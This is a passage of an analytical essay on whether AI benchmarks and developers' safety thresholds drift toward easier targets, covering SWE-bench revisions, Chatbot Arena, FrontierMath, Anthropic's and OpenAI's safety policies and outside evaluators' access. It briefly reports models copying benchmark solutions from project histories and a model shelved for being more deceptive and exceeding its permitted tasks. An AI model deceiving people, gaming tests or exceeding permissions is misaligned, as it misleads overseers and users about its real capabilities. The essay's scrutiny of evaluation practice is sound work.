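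None of these studies tests the fourth sign, that targets move further when someone has more to gain. Researchers could check whether developers rank higher on benchmarks they created than on similar ones from outsiders, and whether the advantage is larger for the developers' most commercially important models. They could also check whether developers drop a benchmark more often after a rival overtakes them on it, which saturation alone would not explain.

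For the fifth sign, the capability scale of Ho and colleagues is a possible yardstick, because a developer cannot raise a model's position on it much by choosing which one or two tests to publish. The scale also agrees well with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond scores alone. Both measures show large gains, which suggests that real improvement is a major reason benchmark scores are rising.

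However, the scale is only partly independent. It combines scores from existing benchmarks, so if developers trained their models for many of those benchmarks at once, the estimated capability would rise. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, and the scale includes some of its models.

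## How individual benchmarks were revised, replaced or gamed

AI developers have helped choose the tasks in one benchmark, funded another, and tested dozens of unreleased models on a third before publishing a score. Each arrangement gave a developer some influence over its own evaluation, but only one clearly made a test easier, and that test had been unfairly hard. When leading models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, designers more often respond with a harder one.

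### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code as it stood at the time. After the model edits the code, hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

Some of the hidden tests required details that no programmer could have guessed. In one task, the code had to display a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released a subset meant to exclude such tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people judging each one. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which any of the three found a serious fault, then chose 500 of the rest, including as many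 of the longer tasks as possible.

The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. If the 500 tasks were typical of those that passed the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, so some of them were solvable. OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably too strict.

Scores can rise after a benchmark is revised because the designers corrected faults or because they made the benchmark easier. Difficulty ratings help to distinguish the two.

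| Version of the test | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20% |
| Without 40 sound but hard tasks | 15 of 50 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 27% |
| Without 20 impossible tasks from each group | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 33% |

Removing hard tasks from a benchmark raises the overall success rate but not the rate within each difficulty group, while removing impossible tasks raises both. OpenAI found that the rate rose within difficulty groups, most clearly among the easier tasks. This did not happen with SWE-bench Lite, an older subset with deliberately easier tasks.

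Discarding sound tasks merely because models fail them would also raise the rate in every group, so this check doesn't rule that out. It is more reassuring that the programmers judged the task descriptions and tests rather than the models' results.

OpenAI had a safety reason to want the change, because it used SWE-bench to monitor how well its models could act on their own. It treats that ability as a safety risk, and a test that underestimated the models would have hidden the risk. A doubled score is also good publicity, but the revision helped every developer's models, so it was not an obvious way to get ahead of rivals.

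### OpenAI turns against its own test

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI then announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were not in the task description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description omitted.

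About 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10%, partly because three people had already approved every task. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Because the engineers looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, they could find tests that were too strict but would have missed most tests that were too lax. Deleting only the tasks they found would therefore have tended to raise scores. If the best model had failed all 82, its score would have risen from 80.9% to about 97%.

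OpenAI gave up the test instead, because it had also found that models had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or the wording of certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that came from a later version of the software and that the hidden tests happened to require. A score that rises this way has the same effect as one-sided gaming, even if no developer intended it. The problem was foreseeable, since OpenAI had warned in its 2024 announcement that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training.

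OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as more difficult. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

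If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving all the sound ones would give a model a score of only 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and its human reviewers found it in 9.4%. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of this copying.

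Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes complaints that OpenAI rejected the test just after Grok 4.5, a model from its rival xAI, had overtaken it. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, The Decoder had also suggested a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. This would be the fourth sign of joint drift, a target that moves when someone gains from the move. But five engineers had reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, which probably took longer than the time between Grok's release and the announcement. Artificial Analysis had also acted before OpenAI, although OpenAI could still have chosen when to publish.

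Both benchmarks remain available. The SWE-bench team still lists results for SWE-bench Verified, so developers can keep competing on it even though OpenAI, which helped create it, no longer endorses it.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own requests, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. Because there are no fixed questions, a developer can't raise its score by memorising answers, but it can choose which model to enter.

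*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, seen the scores and published only one. Meta tested 27 leading up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and Google tested ten in the first three months of that year. The researchers saw no such tests by university labs.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result through luck alone. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

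Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but their simulated figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants and another gives about 50 points for twenty. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. This is right for gains that come from luck. If a model enters with 1,000 votes and a score that is 20 points too high by luck, another 2,000 votes should reduce the excess to about seven.

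New votes do not remove real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in their own tests, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena considers it good to help developers find their best model. That depends on whether visitors' votes reflect general quality or a taste for a certain style of answer.

When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, as one would expect from one-sided gaming. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but training that raises a model's score on one need not raise it equally on the other.

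If such training works, access to the data matters. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena denies favouring large developers and says anyone may test as many variants as its capacity allows. Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, a smaller competitor of Google and OpenAI, and LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

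The Arena's operators had a reason to accommodate developers, because visitors come for the newest models and only developers can supply them. But there is no sign that the operators lowered a standard for any developer in return. Each developer's target is its rivals' scores, which rise as models improve.

The rules have since become stricter. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any score that includes votes from before a model's release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that shows a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

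Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they dislike. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score. The programmer Simon Willison argued at the time that the chance to hide bad results encourages developers to game the ranking. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

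### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored 25.2% on it, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a forum post that The Decoder describes.

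Further details came out in January 2025, after a contractor's complaint drew an apology from Epoch AI's associate director (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, except that it would not get the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission, but Epoch AI could still have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

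OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test. Without breaking this agreement, OpenAI could have raised its score by trying many versions of o3 on the problems and keeping the best. But that would not have been enough to produce o3's 23-point lead. With 300 problems and a score near 25%, the best of 20 equally good versions would score only about five points too high. Training on the solutions could have produced such a lead, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did this.

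Later results make real improvement the more likely explanation. AI systems have since solved problems that nobody had solved before, so the developers can't have trained on the solutions. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

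Epoch AI had an obvious interest in pleasing its client, but there is no evidence that it made the problems easier. It has since set much harder ones. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, for no more than $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AI systems solved none. Neither the developer nor the evaluator has an answer key, so the test is close to an independent measure, although Bloom chose the problems.

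### Harder tests after success

Other designers have also moved to harder tests. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam with four possible answers per question, and leading models now score above 90% on it. Its 2024 successor, MMLU-Pro, has harder questions with up to ten possible answers, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% to about 10%. GPQA was built to contain science questions that specialists could answer but clever outsiders mostly got wrong, even with access to the web. Humanity's Last Exam followed in 2025 with questions from experts in many fields. The ARC-AGI series began with visual puzzles that people find easy. Its designers released a harder second set in 2025, after o3 had scored above 75% on the first, and then moved to interactive games.

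These replacements look more like the ratchet effect than joint drift, since success raised the next target. But developers have little reason to hold back, because one that hides its model's ability loses customers to a rival.

Designers can make a test hard by trying candidate questions on current models and keeping those they get wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This makes those models look worse at first than they are. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly 90% of the time and the other 500 correctly 10% of the time. On one attempt, it will miss about 50 of the first group and 450 of the second. If the designer keeps only those 500 questions, the model's first score on the test is zero, but it will score about 18% on a second attempt.

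Scores on such a benchmark can therefore rise at first without any improvement in the models. The method also disadvantages the models that the designer used for filtering, because a different model of equal ability makes different mistakes and will tend to score higher.

Filtering also concentrates errors, because even an able model will usually miss a question with a wrong answer key. An earlier review by Gema and colleagues (2024) found errors in 6.5% of MMLU's questions. If 65 of 1,000 candidate questions are faulty and models answer half of the sound ones correctly, about 12% of the questions they miss will be faulty. If they answer 90% of the sound ones correctly, that share rises to about 41%. Reviewers therefore have to check missed questions more carefully as models improve.

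Designers can also raise a target by scoring the existing questions more strictly. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and the designers begin to require a correct answer on all of five tries. If the model fails the same 3% of questions every time, its score stays at 97%. If it has an independent 3% chance of a wrong answer on every try, its score falls to about 86%. Designers could lower a target just as easily, for instance by giving a model several tries and counting the best.

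### Searching for faulty tasks with AI

Checking a benchmark by hand takes a lot of work. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead. The agent first collects the files for a task, including the instructions, the software environment and the grading code. It then looks for conflicts between them. For example, the instructions for sorting records might not specify an order, even though the test accepts only one. The agent rates each fault as minor or, if it makes the task unsolvable, major. It also cites the file that contains the evidence and proposes a repair.

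The researchers applied this to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety tests, which often need complicated grading that makes errors more likely.

Human experts checked 56 of the major faults and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partial matches count. If the stricter figure held everywhere, the share of tasks with major faults would be closer to 19% than to 26%. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently corrected. It did flag both tasks that OpenAI had used as its main examples of bad grading in SWE-bench Verified, without having seen OpenAI's post.

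Without the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings. Removing the tasks would have these effects whether they were unsolvable or the agent had mistaken difficult tasks for faulty ones. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, whose developer, Anthropic, competes on the same benchmarks. The human checks are therefore essential. They supported the agent most strongly on SWE-bench Verified, where experts fully confirmed 92% of 25 major faults.

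A correction to a benchmark deserves more trust if an outsider can confirm each fault from the task, without knowing which models failed it. Auditors should also examine the tasks that models pass, because removing tasks whose tests are too lenient would lower some scores. If an audit only raises scores, the auditors may have looked for just one kind of fault.

Readers can judge a revision only if they can see what changed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include a record of its audits, the hidden requirements in its tests and its checks for leaked answers. Ganhotra also proposes scoring models a second time on a cleaner subset of the benchmark where one exists. If the same OpenAI model scores 16% on the old SWE-bench and 33% on the new one, readers can see that the difference comes from the benchmark rather than from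 progress in the model.

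## How safety thresholds and outside testing have changed

In safety testing, AI developers often set their own targets, run the tests and report the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has several times relaxed a safety rule around the time it became hard to meet. It has also added requirements, and it publishes a log of the changes. Outside evaluators have criticised the evidence in its risk reports but mostly accepted the conclusions. They need the company's permission to see much of that evidence.

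Here, a model passes if it stays below a capability threshold, or if it crosses the threshold and the developer's safeguards meet the required standard. A developer can make passing easier by raising the threshold, lowering the standard for safeguards, or testing less thoroughly or less often.

### Three days late

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards the company would need at each one. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. New laws increasingly treat these policies as a way to hold developers to account (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), so a change to one company's policy can matter outside that company.

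The first version of Anthropic's policy required new tests every three months. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), one round in 2024 finished three days late, and the company then extended the interval to six months. The delay had given staff time to improve their elicitation (their efforts to get a model to show the most it can do), and Anthropic wanted to avoid rushing this work in future.

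Rushed tests can miss an ability that a model has. But a one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, and a longer interval gives models more time to cross a threshold unnoticed. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a score of 50% on a benchmark with a steepness of 3 would rise to about 60% in three months and 70% in six.

Anthropic reported three other shortfalls at the same time. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without making a policy update that may have been required. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the policy's safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. The company promised to track gaps in elicitation more carefully. For the other two shortfalls and the late tests, it changed the wording of the policy.

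Anthropic probably wasn't trying to hide easier targets, since it published this list, and it judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. They still illustrate how a rule can drift toward existing practice when the people who find it inconvenient can also rewrite it.

### Eight days before a launch

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the requirements for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The standard had already excluded thefts by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A revised footnote extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time.

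This change resembles a walk-down more than any other in the log, because Anthropic lowered the target shortly before it had to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have failed the older version. Engineers also learn which attacks a standard can realistically stop as they put it into practice, so an honest correction might well come at the same time.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had added requirements in version 2.1 of the policy. The company introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels, and committed to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. These additions count against the idea that the policy only became easier, although adopting a threshold places little burden on a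 company when current models are far from reaching it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two AI research thresholds. A model crosses this threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining the most immediate risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and how the company had reduced them. But Anthropic added that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

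METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, describes the assessment in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%.

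Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five employees had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them before reporting this result. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five, however, had never directly answered the question.

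If all 16 employees privately thought the model had a 40% chance of qualifying, they would all choose the lowest answer, and the survey would look unanimous even though they considered the chance substantial. Following up only on the high answers also corrects mistakes in just one direction, because an employee who misread the question and made the model look too weak would not have received a message.

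METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it still found the evidence inadequate. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low because its own tests suggested this and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. This outside evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, so this case lacks the fifth sign of joint drift, an independent yardstick that doesn't show the same success.

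### Version 3.0

Two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold it had found hard to rule out. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 has a single AI research threshold: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had previously used this description for the higher of its two thresholds. It no longer commits to making an affirmative case, though it recommends that the industry as a whole provide a "strong argument" at that threshold.

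Anthropic also removed language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It changed a stricter level of security, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, from a requirement for itself to a recommendation for the industry.

The timing fits the first two signs, because the threshold moved out of reach when Anthropic could no longer confidently say that its models were below it. The statement about Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, because a complete rewrite probably takes longer than two weeks. But Anthropic had already reported the same difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5, and that may have contributed.

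Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down while less careful developers did not, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also gave a reason close to the theory of easy targets. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Removing that penalty makes it easier to answer honestly whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it also means the answer has fewer consequences.

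Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. None of the safeguards already in place became weaker. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some people have lost trust in the company's commitments altogether.

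Version 3.0 kept a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures and added a requirement that the company publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports can cover models that the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund value this transparency but point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

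Of the later revisions, version 3.1 probably loosened the policy and version 3.2 clearly tightened it. Readers had noticed that "compressing two years of progress into one" could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities overall, which is probably harder because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic says this did not significantly change the policy. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

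In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the company's August report, the outside evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the clearest disagreement so far between the company and an outside evaluator about a threshold, though METR did not find that Anthropic was wrong.

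### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has also become looser in some ways and stricter in others. The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing a model still rated critical in any category.

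The second version, from April 2025, removed persuasion from the main categories and left it to other company rules. It replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a model that reaches the High threshold if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also began requiring written reports on how well its safeguards work, and added research categories for newer concerns, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests.

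A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's old footnote had a similar effect, so each company's target could fall because of what a competitor did. If several developers have such a clause, one can lower its standard and give the others grounds to follow, without any agreement between them. In the earnings game, the movement comes from the company and the analysts who judge it. Competition could also raise standards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

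### Public goals as guidance

The nearest equivalent of earnings guidance in AI is a public goal that a developer sets for itself. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "ambitious but achievable" rather than as hard commitments. On April 2, 2026, 37 days later, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

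A company can easily control whether it meets goals like these. A pump maker can confidently promise to start designing a quieter motor by summer, but not to make the motor quieter. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which is a small step toward harder targets.

OpenAI set a more difficult goal in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met the first goal, but it had not published a test for it in advance. Altman's announcement included no list of tasks, success rate or independent judge, so OpenAI could decide what counted as an "intern" after it knew what its models could do.

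There is little sign that OpenAI had chosen a goal it was sure to meet. Altman said at the time that the company might fail completely, whereas most managers in Call and colleagues' survey privately expected to beat the midpoint of their published guidance. AI models also improved a great deal over those eleven months, so OpenAI may have set an ambitious goal and reached it. Without a fixed test, outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether it defined "intern" generously. The company still has more than a year to publish a test for the 2028 goal.

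### The model that OpenAI held back

The strongest evidence against a general drift toward easy safety tests is that an OpenAI model failed one. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

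OpenAI controlled the model, the tests and the standard, so it could have relaxed the standard with little chance of outsiders noticing. Instead it gave up a planned release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate structure, quotes Zico Kolter, the chair of the company's safety committee, as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay before this. Its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and Kolter reported no resistance from the company. The campaign found this encouraging, but it lacked details about when and why the committee had stepped in, and it criticised other parts of OpenAI's oversight.

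Shelving GPT-6.1 may have served both commercial and safety interests, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that fails a test they don't care about, such as one for dangerous biological knowledge.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode would be a good example of real improvement if that model passed the same tests at the same standard, but the shelving would be weaker evidence if the standard changed between the two models. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

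### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Analysts depend on managers for information, and outside AI evaluators depend on developers even more, because they often can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR says on its website that AI companies give it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use.

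The terms have become more favourable to evaluators, though unevenly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, the company could veto publication. A pilot study of the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally then became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the four companies could veto that report, but any of them could have left the study without the public knowing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could again veto publication.

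Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and normally can't see the design of the models. METR must keep the team's work separate from the rest of its staff.

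Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, such as trade secrets. Anthropic also decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly what access it received and whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's approval before they publish.

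OpenAI made similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently on an agreed range of topics, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | The developer's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
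| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Veto and deletions | No deletions; METR found the evidence inadequate |
| METR's study of four companies | No veto; deletion of non-public information; silent exit | METR published the report and described its compromises |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the August report | Veto and deletions | No deletions; no change to the conclusions |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | No veto; deletions within set categories | Began in October 2026 |
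| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Deletion of confidential information; requests for delay | Announced in November 2026 |

A company's deletions can matter a great deal even if it can't veto a report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

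### Who pays

Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture doesn't fit these criteria easily, because Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support such evaluators.

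Anthropic is discussing trials that METR and other nonprofit evaluators would pay for themselves. METR can probably afford this, since its *Updates* mention commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. According to the marketing agency Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and doesn't make this depend on a favourable result.

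A payment that doesn't depend on the verdict can still influence it if the evaluator hopes for another contract. In the shading model, k, the value an evaluator places on a pass, includes future business as well as the current fee. An evaluator with its own funding has a lower k, but k is still above zero because the evaluator needs access for future tests.

### Has access softened a verdict?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's report on the four companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that this affected the study's design and smaller decisions. It objected to deletions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

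METR says its need for access slightly affected what it published. There is no documented case of this changing METR's overall verdict, and some of the published reviews are quite harsh. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no deletions.

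Readers see only the reviews that companies allow, so they may not know if a verdict was softened or suppressed. During the review of the February report, however, METR was free to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. But in the four-company study, a fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR found and left without readers knowing.

METR also published two versions of its February review. The second dropped one significant criticism and one minor one because Anthropic had responded by agreeing to correct its account of the staff survey. METR kept its main objections, and anyone can compare the two versions, so it doesn't appear to have given way to the company.

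Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons to expect some softening in METR's evaluations, but they don't show that it has happened.

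METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence or safeguards while agreeing that the risk is low. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio put more than 70 additional questions to Anthropic over two months, then also agreed with the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators would reach such conclusions if the risk was low, but also if they were reluctant to contradict a company on the point that matters most. For the February report, METR relied partly on facts that anyone can check, such as the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research, which favours the first explanation. A harder test will come when an evaluator with something to lose believes that the risk is high.

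### Fixing thresholds in advance

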